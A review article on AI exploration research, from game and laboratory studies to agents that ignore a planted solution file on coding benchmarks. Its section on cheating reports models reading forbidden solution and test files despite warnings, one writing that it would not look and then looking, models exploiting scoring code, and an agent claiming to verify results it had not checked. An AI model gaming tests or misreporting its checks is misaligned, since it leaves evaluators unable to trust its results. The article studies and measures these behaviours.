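A coding agent can read a file before changing it. In a puzzle game or a laboratory, an agent often has nothing to read and can learn how things work only by trying them, so each action is also a way of looking. Studies of such settings have found opposite effects of reasoning on exploration. In a game study from early 2025, the reasoning model o1 explored far better than models that answered directly. In a 2026 study of laboratory design, models with reasoning turned on stayed closer to what they had already tried than they did with it off.

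### Combining elements in a game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to try to make a new one. Water and fire, for example, make steam. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. All ten pairs available at the start work, but successes become rarer as the collection grows, so random guessing soon becomes ineffective.

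The researchers measured two motives for choosing an element. Uncertainty-driven exploration favours elements that the player has seldom used:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of trials so far and t is how often the player has chosen the element. After 100 trials, an unused element scores about 2.1 and one chosen 20 times scores about 0.5.

Empowerment is the pursuit of options that open further options. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so "human" is worth more, although each counts as a single discovery. For a pair of elements A and B,

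E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ P(the result is i) × E(i)

where the sum runs over every element i. Suppose one pair has a 50% chance of making an element with an empowerment of 80, and another has a 90% chance of making one with an empowerment of 10. The first scores 40 and the second scores 9, so the riskier pair is the better choice. A player can track uncertainty just by counting, but judging empowerment takes some idea of what the elements are.

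In 500 trials, Llama 3.1 8B found 9 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, GPT-4o found 35 and o1 found 177. People found 42, but 90% of the 29,493 human players stopped before 500 trials, and the average player made only about 159. o1's lead over people is therefore less secure than the averages suggest, but its lead over the other models is unaffected because they had the same number of trials.

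Pan and colleagues then estimated how much each motive influenced the players' choices. The direct-answer models relied mainly on uncertainty and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave more weight to both than people did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, led the direct-answer models to try more new pairs, but most of those pairs failed.

DeepSeek-R1, the other reasoning model tested, reached roughly human level. In one trial, it reviewed its earlier attempts, rejected several pairs it had already tried, and chose city and water as a possible way to make a port. The pair failed, but it was a new and sensible guess. When prompted to reason step by step and avoid repeats, GPT-4o averaged 43 elements, which wasn't a significant improvement.

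These results suggest that reasoning training helps, but o1 and GPT-4o differ in other ways. Players have also published the game's recipes online, so o1 may have memorized some of them.

### The "thinking too fast" explanation

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. Pan and colleagues looked for the layer where each motive appeared, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into individual features. In Llama 3.1 70B, the feature that best matched the model's choices was in layer 1, the best match for uncertainty was in layer 2, and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72. They infer that the model commits to a choice before it has processed empowerment, which they call thinking too fast. A model that writes out its reasoning first might avoid this, because it can use that reasoning when it chooses.

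One of their own tests fits this explanation poorly. When they switched off the empowerment feature, the model's choices depended on empowerment even less than before. If the model had already made its choice in the first layers, a change in layer 72 should have had no effect.

They also did this analysis only on the two Llama models, so it can't show why o1 did better. They acknowledge that the cause remains unclear.

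### Choosing laboratory experiments

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, gave five newer models a more practical search problem. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven datasets of proteins, chemical reactions and materials. For one dataset, the model had to find the conditions that gave a reaction the highest yield, from 1,728 combinations of 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations. In each of ten rounds, it picked five combinations and then saw their recorded yields, so it could test only 50, or about 3%.

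Each model ran with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and as an agent with a statistical tool. On average, none of these setups matched the best statistical method for the dataset.

The models chose combinations closer to those they had already tested when reasoning was on than when it was off. Of the statistical methods compared, only directed evolution, which changes one component of the best combination found so far, stayed closer. Reasoning didn't look worse on every measure, though, since the models without it avoided combinations with uncertain outcomes at least as much as directed evolution did.

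The reasoning models nevertheless wrote about exploring in 92% of their traces. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for hypotheses that would "maximize discovery potential". To find out whether the models did explore, Akke and colleagues used three measures:

- Novelty is the share of components in which a new combination differs from the most similar one already tested.
- Rarity is higher when the combination uses values that the model has seldom chosen. For each component it is −log[(c + 1)/(m + n)] / log(m + n), where c is how often the value has appeared, m is the number of earlier tests and n is the number of possible values. The score is the average over the components.
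- Coverage gain is the increase in the share of all possible values that the model has tried at least once.

To see how they differ, suppose the model has tested two reactions that share no ingredient or setting. The ingredients and settings have 26 possible values in all (4 + 12 + 4 + 3 + 3).

| Next reaction | Novelty | Rarity | Coverage gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first reaction at a new temperature | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1/26 = 0.04 |
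| Three components from the first reaction and two from the second | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Five values not yet tried | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5/26 = 0.19 |

The researchers subtracted the score that a random choice would get. On novelty, the reasoning models scored about 0.3 below random. A good searcher can also score below random, because it concentrates on promising areas, but the reasoning models scored lower than both statistical methods used for comparison. The method that always picked the highest predicted yield scored about 0.25 below random, and the one that gave extra credit for uncertainty scored about 0.15 below.

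### Meaning to explore and managing it

A language-model judge rated how strongly each reasoning trace expressed an intention to explore. After adjusting for exploration being easier in early rounds, the researchers found no detectable correlation between these ratings and novelty or rarity, and only a weak positive correlation with coverage gain.

Akke and colleagues found that in 94% of cases where a model proposed exploring certain values, it tested at least one of them in that round. A model can do this by using one untried ligand in an otherwise familiar reaction, which reveals little about the other options. The researchers therefore describe the problem as a lack of ability rather than a failure to follow through. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty left all three measures essentially unchanged, as you'd expect if the models were already trying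 to do so.

The statistical tool gave the agents part of the ability they lacked. It fitted a model to the results so far and predicted the outcome of each untested combination, with an uncertainty for each prediction. One of its ranking methods, upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction, so a combination can rank highly because little is known about it. With the tool, the correlation between intention and exploration became positive on all three measures. The agents' behaviour also moved about halfway towards that of the uncertainty-seeking statistical methods.

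They moved further when the researchers removed the list of earlier results from the prompt, so that the agents could get those results only through the tool. The researchers also switched off the tool's filters, but doing that alone made little difference in a separate test on two models. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models are "context-sticky", meaning they choose options close to the examples in their context.

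However, more exploration didn't reliably improve results. Without the list, performance rose on some datasets and fell on others, and the tool itself didn't reliably improve performance either.

Ignoring new results doesn't seem to explain why the models stayed close to familiar options. The researchers tracked the beliefs expressed in the models' reasoning and found that, on average, these beliefs moved too far in response to new results, especially after the first round. The test relies on the fact that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it expected to become more optimistic about a ligand, it would already be more optimistic.

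### People and models in unfamiliar grid worlds

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with people in 43 small grid worlds, each with its own hidden rules. Players could press arrow keys, click on squares, wait or reset the world, and their only goal was to learn how it worked. In a test afterwards, they had to predict a hidden part of the grid, notice when a rule changed or bring the grid into a given state.

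In one world, people clicked on 75.7 different squares on average, while the five models averaged between 7.0 and 23.3. In another, people averaged 55.0 and the models between 5.3 and 15.7. Warrier and colleagues write that people clicked on more squares than every model in every world, but in their table at least one model is ahead in 13 of the 43 worlds. People's sessions also probably lasted longer, which would have given them more chances to click on new squares. The researchers report a roughly tenfold difference in session length between people and models, and the human version of the game advanced several steps a second.

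Clicking on more squares wasn't always useful, either. In one world, people clicked on a single square on average and o3 clicked on 11.3. A better measure is the share of a world's rules that the player triggered at least once. People triggered 92.5% of them and the models between 69.3% and 82.5%. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, and this relationship was statistically significant for four of the five models.

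People reset every world at least once, then tended to repeat much of what they had done before, which makes it possible to change one thing and see its effect. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. When models did reset, their actions before and after were much less alike than people's were.

An agent can also learn by waiting. In one world, Claude noted that the left arrow moved a blue square to the right and that the other three arrows moved it to the left. During the test, the square moved while nobody was pressing anything, so it had probably been moving on its own during exploration too. Claude's notes on the exploration phase show no attempt to wait and watch. Claude had tried a "step" command, which wasn't an available action, and concluded that nothing moved automatically.

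On the tests, people scored 90.2% and the best of the original five models, o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 39.9%. The human figure is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt, so the gap with a typical person is smaller. The study shows that the models explored less effectively than people, but not whether reasoning was the cause, because all of them were reasoning models.

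### Why the answers differ

In the game study, Pan and colleagues compared o1 with people and with older direct-answer models such as GPT-4o. In the laboratory study, Akke and colleagues compared their models with statistical methods designed for this kind of search, which is a much harder test than exploring better than GPT-4o.

The laboratory study also turned reasoning off in models that had already been trained to reason, so it would miss any exploration skill they kept from that training.

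Exploration also depends on what the options are. Little Alchemy 2 has far too many pairs of elements to try them all, but the elements' names suggest which pairs are worth trying. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, likewise found that language models help with exploration when the options are numerous and meaningful. They found reasoning models most promising for exploitation, which means using what is already known.

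In chemistry, a familiar name can mislead a model. The best ligand for the reaction described above is the obscure CgMe-PPh. When GPT-5.4 saw the real names, it chose CgMe-PPh in only 5.6% of its selections and the popular X-Phos in 63.3%. It sometimes called CgMe-PPh a possible "high-value exploration target" and then didn't test it. When the researchers disguised the whole task as a choice among everyday objects such as cars and trees, it chose the best option 48.5% of the time. With the real names, the model does seem to have stuck to its prior knowledge, despite the general tendency to overreact to data.

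Reasoning has mixed effects when a task has no meaningful names to guide the model. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (*Failing to Explore*, 2026) tested small models on three abstract searches: finding the highest point on a hidden curve, finding the most valuable node in a tree and satisfying hidden logical rules. Each search contained a trap, such as a low peak that was easy to find. The table shows the average result after 48 queries as a share of the best possible result. The figure before each arrow is for little or no reasoning, and the figure after it is for a moderate amount.

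| Search | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | Simple search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Logical rules | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.54 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.84 |

Reasoning lowered the score in six of the nine comparisons, though two of the drops were only 0.01. A search program a few lines long beat every model. The models tended to settle on an early find and keep searching near it, much as the laboratory models did.

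Starting over often helped. When JafariRaviz and colleagues split the 48 queries among four separate runs and kept the best result, GPT-5 nano with reasoning rose from 0.48 to 0.96 on the curve, but Qwen3-8B with reasoning barely improved, from 0.29 to 0.30. Each run began without the earlier results in its prompt, so GPT-5 nano's improvement fits the idea that models stick to the examples they can see.

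How a developer adds reasoning may matter too. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (2026), adding a separate "thinker" to the model that acts led to more varied actions and less repetition.

### When trying something new is the wrong choice

Little Alchemy 2 always gives the same result for the same pair, so repeating a failed pair is a waste. But laboratory measurements vary, so a high reading may be luck. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated this problem with 60 noisy measurements of protein variants. At each step, the agent could test a new variant or measure an old one again, and at the end it had to name the best variant.

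The experiments used an artificial set of variants and two based on real proteins, including GB1. In the artificial set, the best variants were so close together that a single reading of each couldn't reliably rank them. In GB1 they were further apart, and one reading was usually enough. The table shows how much of its budget each model used for repeat tests and the true value of its final choice (the best possible was 8.76). The scripted rule makes small changes to its best variant so far and repeats a fixed number of tests.

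| | Repeats, artificial set | Final choice | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models retested the same variants far too often, even when the researchers removed the noise and a repeat could reveal nothing. Switching on reasoning didn't solve this for Opus 4.7 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still used most of their budgets on repeats. Giving the models a list of ten promising untried variants helped more. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tested only 3.9 different variants per run without the list, and DeepSeek V3.1 only 2.4. With the list, the value of their final choices rose by more than three points. Like the chemistry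 agents, these models explored better when a statistical model suggested what to try.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. In the artificial set, it explored about as well as the scripted rule, but it lost more by choosing the wrong variant from those it had tested. It sometimes reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens before one round of orders, yet in 78% of those runs it had measured its final choice only once.

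## Agents that see a solution and ignore it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed the complete solution to each task inside the agent's environment. They recorded separately whether the agent came across the solution and whether it opened or used it. The agents usually came across the solution but often didn't open or use it. The researchers conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognize and investigate relevant observations that they didn't expect. One model used the solution more often when it reasoned more, the opposite of what you'd expect if reasoning made agents neglect their environment.

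### Planting the solution

The researchers call this method solution injection and used it on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They used the first version of Terminal-Bench, which has 80 command-line tasks, such as building a Linux kernel or configuring a network. Each task has an isolated environment, tests that check the result, and a human-verified solution. For both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in the agent's working directory as a script named solution.sh.

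The third benchmark, AppWorld, tests everyday digital chores. *AppWorld Challenge*, a Princeton leaderboard, describes a simulated world of about 100 people and nine apps, which agents operate through 457 APIs (commands meant for software). In one task, the agent must text the user's roommates and friends who don't have a Venmo account. The agent can list its commands by typing "cli --help". The researchers added a command called "solution" to this list and noted there that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

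Each agent attempted every task ten times. Discovery@k is the probability that the solution shows up in the tool results of at least one of k attempts. Interaction@k is the probability that the agent opens, runs or calls it in at least one of k attempts. If either event happened in c of n attempts at a task, its score for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers average this over all tasks.

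Suppose an agent sees solution.sh in 8 of 10 attempts and opens it in 2 of those 8. Discovery@1 is 80% and interaction@1 is 20%, so the agent opened the file in a quarter of the attempts where it saw it. Of the 120 possible sets of three attempts, 56 include neither of the two that opened the file, so interaction@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Discovery@3 is 100% because only two attempts missed the file, so any set of three includes at least one that saw it.

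A solution can count as discovered even if the model paid no attention to it, because its name may have appeared in a long list of files. Interaction means that a command mentioned the solution by name, so deleting the file would count, but printing every file in the folder with one general command might not.

### How often agents used it

The table shows discovery@1 and interaction@1, in percent. The last column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1. The Command A model is a Cohere reasoning model that the researchers trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

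| Benchmark | Model | Came across it | Used it | Used it once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| | Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| | Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 97.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
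| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| | Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

Even at the best settings, agents ignored the solutions they discovered in most runs on SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld. Engländer and colleagues present this as a general result, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used most of the solutions they came across.

The instructions differed between benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. The Terminal-Bench prompt told agents to explore and then "investigate every file you discovered", so an agent that didn't open solution.sh was also disobeying an instruction. The AppWorld prompt required agents to run "cli --help", so nearly all of them saw the solution command without looking for it. The SWE-bench prompt suggested reading the relevant code, reproducing the bug, editing the code and checking the fix, but didn't mention other files.

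The same agent was also inconsistent across attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution file in 37.1% of runs. It was able to use the file on most tasks, though, since it did so at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of them.

With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld it rose from 40.5% to 43.1%, but most of that increase must be due to chance. The percentages fit a set of 57 tasks, which would mean that only about three of 570 runs called the solution command.

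### More reasoning led to more use

The researchers also ran gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, with the same weights, tools and tasks:

| Effort | Terminal-Bench: came across it | Used it once found | SWE-bench Verified: came across it | Used it once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 17.65% | 35.5% | 2% |
| Medium | 76.0% | 36.68% | 91.1% | 6% |
| High | 81.2% | 45.69% | 98.2% | 18% |

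At higher reasoning effort, the model came across the solution more often and was more likely to use it when it did. This is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't always make an agent ignore what it sees in its environment. On AppWorld, however, the model never used the solution at low or medium effort and hardly ever at high effort.

All the models in the study are reasoning models, so the experiment can't show whether a non-reasoning model would use the solution more or less often. The researchers could have run GLM-4.5, which they also tested, with thinking both on and off, as Meituan had for *VitaBench*, but they don't report doing so.

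The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b with and without its reasoning from earlier turns. The model used the solution in 35.8% of Terminal-Bench runs when it kept that reasoning and in 40.4% when they discarded it. This fits Cuadron and colleagues' suggestion that a model's own reasoning can overshadow tool results, but the difference is small and success rates hardly changed.

### An editing tool and stronger prompts

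The researchers compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They tested both on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses, Terminus and SWE-agent. In each cell, the figure before the arrow is for the command line alone, and the figure after it is for the command line plus the editor.

| Model and harness | Used the solution once found | Solved, unmodified tasks |
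|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 18% → 11% | 45.9% → not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 18% → 9% | 5.8% → 50.8% |
| Command A, Terminus | 23% → 20% | 34.1% → 40.4% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 12% → 6% | 23.2% → 34.2% |

This version of Command A had practised fixing bugs with only a command line, yet it also used the solution less when it had an editor, so the habit probably came from earlier training. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor tends to start editing without first examining its surroundings. They summarize the result by saying that agents used the solution roughly twice as often without the editor, but that was only true in SWE-agent.

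Agents that used the solution did so at about the same point with the editor (median step 18) as without it (median step 15). The editor seems to have stopped some agents from opening the file, but not to have delayed the others.

Prompts had a more encouraging effect. These are gpt-oss-120b's results on Terminal-Bench with five prompts:

| Prompt | Used the solution | Solved, unmodified tasks |
|---|---|---|
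| Basic | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Explore the environment first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Explore and be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Explore and reflect after each step | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Explore and investigate every file | 37.1% | 44.5% |

The prompts rank in the same order on both measures. Ordinary files can contain information that a task needs, so an agent told to read more of them would plausibly also do better when no solution is there. Telling agents to explore before acting raised success on unmodified tasks by an average of 2.6 points across the three benchmarks.

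The reflection prompt printed in the appendix also includes the instruction to investigate every file, yet agents used the solution less with this prompt than with the same instruction without the request to reflect. Either the appendix is wrong or adding the request to reflect reduced the instruction's benefit.

Engländer and colleagues claim more generally that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. But in their results, the editor reduced use of the solution and raised success, which contradicts this claim. Opening a planted file can show that an agent is reading more widely, but an agent can also improve for reasons unrelated to reading.

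### Training on a narrow set of tasks

To study the effect of training, the researchers trained three versions of Command A, one on a broad range of command-line tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, one on AppWorld tasks and one on fixing software bugs. For each task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful one as a training example.

| Tested on | Practised on | Came across the solution | Used it | Used it once found |
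|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| | AppWorld | 65.2% | 40.8% | 63% |
| | Software bugs | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| AppWorld | Command-line tasks | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |
| | AppWorld | 98.4% | 3.7% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command-line tasks | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| | Software bugs | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |

The researchers conclude that narrow training reduces curiosity, based mainly on the version trained on AppWorld. On Terminal-Bench, however, that version was just as likely as the broadly trained one to use a solution it had found. It used fewer solutions overall because it found fewer. It used a smaller share of the solutions it found only on AppWorld. On SWE-bench Verified, training on software bugs instead made the agent more likely to use the solution.

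The AppWorld version also solved more of the unmodified AppWorld tasks on a single attempt, 43.8% compared with 34.7% for the broadly trained version. With ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks at least once, 64.3% compared with 62.0%. Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow training makes an agent try fewer kinds of solution. But the ten-attempt gap is little more than one task out of 57, although it is an average over three training runs.

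Keeping only the shortest successful attempts may have discouraged all three versions from looking around, because extra reading tends to make an attempt longer. Ye and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning made agents explore less when it rewarded only task success.

Engländer and colleagues also tried to train the habit directly. They selected attempts in which the agent showed curiosity in its first turn, removed files partway through a task and then put them back, and inserted bad turns from which the agent had to recover. None of these methods made agents use the solution more often.

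### Failing to notice or declining to cheat

A model that rarely used the solution may still have noticed it, but avoided it because using it looked like cheating. All three prompts told the agent that it would be graded, which could have made a file called solution.sh seem off-limits.

To find out why agents left the solution alone, the researchers gave a language-model judge the runs in which an agent had seen it but not used it. The judge read the reasoning and actions from the three turns after each sighting and put each run in one of five categories:

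| Benchmark and model | Never mentioned it | Mentioned it, took no action | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GLM-4.7 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
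| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The fifth category, suspecting a trap, was empty. The researchers conclude that agents don't register the solution as relevant. In one AppWorld run, for example, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning listed "solution" among the available apps, between a note-taking app and a bill-splitting app, and the model then looked up the commands for the phone.

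But the judge had no category for runs in which the model thought using the solution would be cheating. It would have had to classify such a run as the model preferring its own approach or taking no action, and on Terminal-Bench those two categories cover almost half of gpt-oss-120b's cases. According to the discussion section, the agents' reasoning doesn't mention the solution at all, but this is wrong for half of those runs.

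A model can also avoid a file without writing down why, and its written reasons may not predict what it does. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work and then opened it in its next call.

Renaming the file gives better evidence, because an agent has no obvious reason to think that opening a README.md file is cheating. When the researchers put the solution in one on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened or used it in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for solution.sh. This suggests that the word "solution" wasn't why the model often ignored the file. But the plain name may have made opening the file seem less like cheating and also made the file look less useful, with the two effects cancelling out.

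On SWE-bench Verified, the model used a file named SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0% of runs, slightly less than the 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh. All the names tested on this benchmark included the word "solution", so they don't help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also made the solution harder to use. Splitting it across two files made no difference, but encrypting it and leaving decoding instructions reduced use to 19.6%. The model then solved only 37.9% of tasks, compared with 44.5% when no solution was available, possibly because some attempts to decode the file wasted time.

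In another test, when an agent first saw solution.sh, the harness sent a prompt asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant. The prompt didn't give permission to use the file, but use rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. Agents had therefore probably ignored the file in some of the earlier runs through inattention.

Permission may also affect whether a model uses a solution. The model solved 61.7% of tasks when the researchers placed the solution in its own first thought, and 76.3% when they put it in the user's request. The information was the same in both cases, so the model may have trusted the solution more when it came from the user. When the researchers told it to find and run solution.sh, the model used the file in 95.0% of runs and solved 81.7% of tasks.

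Newer models respond to hints about what is allowed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested five models from 2026 with the reference solution and tests in a folder named "admin". With no warning, the models accessed those files in 23% to 48% of runs. A vague warning against solving the task in an unintended way cut the rate by roughly half for four of the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose. When explicitly told not to access solution or test files, no model did so in more than 7% of runs. The study doesn't show how often the models saw the files and ignored them.

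The neglect may also be fading as models improve. Phan and colleagues gave agents tasks that called for independent work and planted clues to a forbidden answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and were less likely to cheat after finding one. Whether that reflects better judgment or less attention is unclear, since both would produce the same result. (Some models go further and exploit the code that scores them.)

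Agents also fail to react to what they see when no cheating is involved. In a Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum, but the data file used wavelengths instead of the usual wavenumbers. The agent looked for the peaks at the usual positions anyway. It then claimed to check the results but missed obviously wrong values, such as negative peak heights.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling any of this curiosity. They would reserve the word for agents that predict how their environment will respond, improve those predictions as they act, choose actions for what they expect to learn, and retain what they learn. One test they propose is whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. Opening solution.sh wouldn't pass that test, because it is the quickest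 way to finish the task.

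## Reading code before editing it, and whether the agent succeeds

A planted solution helps any agent that opens and uses it. Reading ordinary project code is less certain to help, and it takes time and tokens. Agents that read more before their first edit usually solve more tasks, but they also tend to run on better models, so the reading may not be why they succeed.

### Why failed runs are longer

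Mehtiyev and Assunção's 9,374 runs came from the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The 19 agents combined 8 harnesses with 14 language models, and nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção could therefore compare successes with failures in two ways.

The two comparisons gave opposite results. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its own successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern in three agents, so a long run looks like a bad sign.

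When different agents attempted the same task, however, the successful runs tended to be longer. They were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, solved | 50 steps, solved | 60 steps, failed |
| Weak agent | 25 steps, solved | 45 steps, failed | 55 steps, failed |

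The strong agent's successful runs average 40 steps, and its one failed run took 60. The weak agent's one successful run took 25 steps, and its failed runs average 50. Each agent's failed runs are longer because they happen on the harder tasks, which take both agents more steps. The agents' outcomes differed only on the medium task, where the strong agent succeeded and took more steps than the weak agent, which failed.

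The real data fit this explanation, since all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents could solve. But the agents that solve a task others fail are usually the stronger ones, and they may take more steps whether or not those steps help. Neither comparison shows what would happen if an agent worked for longer.

### How the better agents start

Mehtiyev and Assunção then ranked the 19 agents on three habits in how they used their steps, and compared each ranking with a ranking by share of tasks solved. A rank correlation of +1 means two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

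| Habit | How they measured it | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Late first edit | Number of steps before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Early patching | Share of the first ten steps spent on edits | −0.78 |
| Validation | Share of all steps spent on tests and scripts that reproduce the bug | +0.50 |

The first two rows are nearly the same finding, because an agent that waits nine steps before editing can't spend many of its first ten steps on edits. The 19 agents also aren't independent cases, because several share a model or a harness. An agent running ByteDance's Doubao model is an exception to the validation finding, as it solved 78.5% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. The researchers suggest that the model writes correct fixes without needing tests, though their rules for classifying actions may also have missed some of its checks.

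In one of two 32-step runs on the same bug, an agent running Kimi K2 browsed the code first, made a series of failed edits and finally passed a test. In the other, an agent running GPT-4 edited the code at its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors until it had no more fixes to try or no steps left.

These habits hardly changed with the size of the fix. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large fixes, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness waited about 9.5 steps on both. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents don't adapt their approach to the task, but they measured complexity by the number of lines in the reference fix, which their own paper shows is a poor guide to difficulty. Agents also took more steps on harder tasks, so they do adapt how long they work, even if they always start the same way.

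The habits seem to come mainly from the model. Claude 4 Sonnet made about 18 validation actions per run in one harness and 20 in another, although one harness's instructions were 16 times as long as the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended more on its harness. It solved 33.6% of tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, whose longer instructions set out a workflow that begins with exploration. But Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the two results may come from different versions.

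### When reading isn't enough

Among the tasks whose fix changed at most ten lines in one file, there were 12 that no agent solved. In all 12, the best agent found the right file, and in ten it edited that file. It usually failed because it changed the wrong part of the program's design.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution internally. The bug saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reloaded the chart. The correct three-line fix saves the original value. The agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by changing four files that handle display. More reading might not have helped, because the agent had already found the facts it needed. (When all 19 agents fail a task, its hidden tests may also demand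 something that the bug report doesn't make clear.)

Majgaonkar and colleagues similarly found that agents identified the right files in 72% to 81% of failed runs. They also describe an agent that worked out why the code checker Pylint was checking files it should have skipped, and planned a fix. The agent then read so much about Pylint's settings that it reached a limit before making the fix.

### Fifteen models on unpublished code

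Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IDE-Bench*, tested 15 models on 80 tasks in eight codebases that had never been online, so the models couldn't have memorized the code. Each model made five attempts at each task. The researchers counted tool calls before the first edit, and these are the three highest and three lowest averages:

| Model | Tool calls before first edit | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
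| GPT 5.2 | 11.00 | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.28 | 32.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.69 | 75.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.45 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.18 | 16.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.12 | 2.4% |

Models that averaged at least eight calls before editing succeeded in 60.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for those that averaged fewer than four. Part of this gap may reflect how well the models follow instructions, because every model's prompt included instructions to search the code and read the relevant files before editing.

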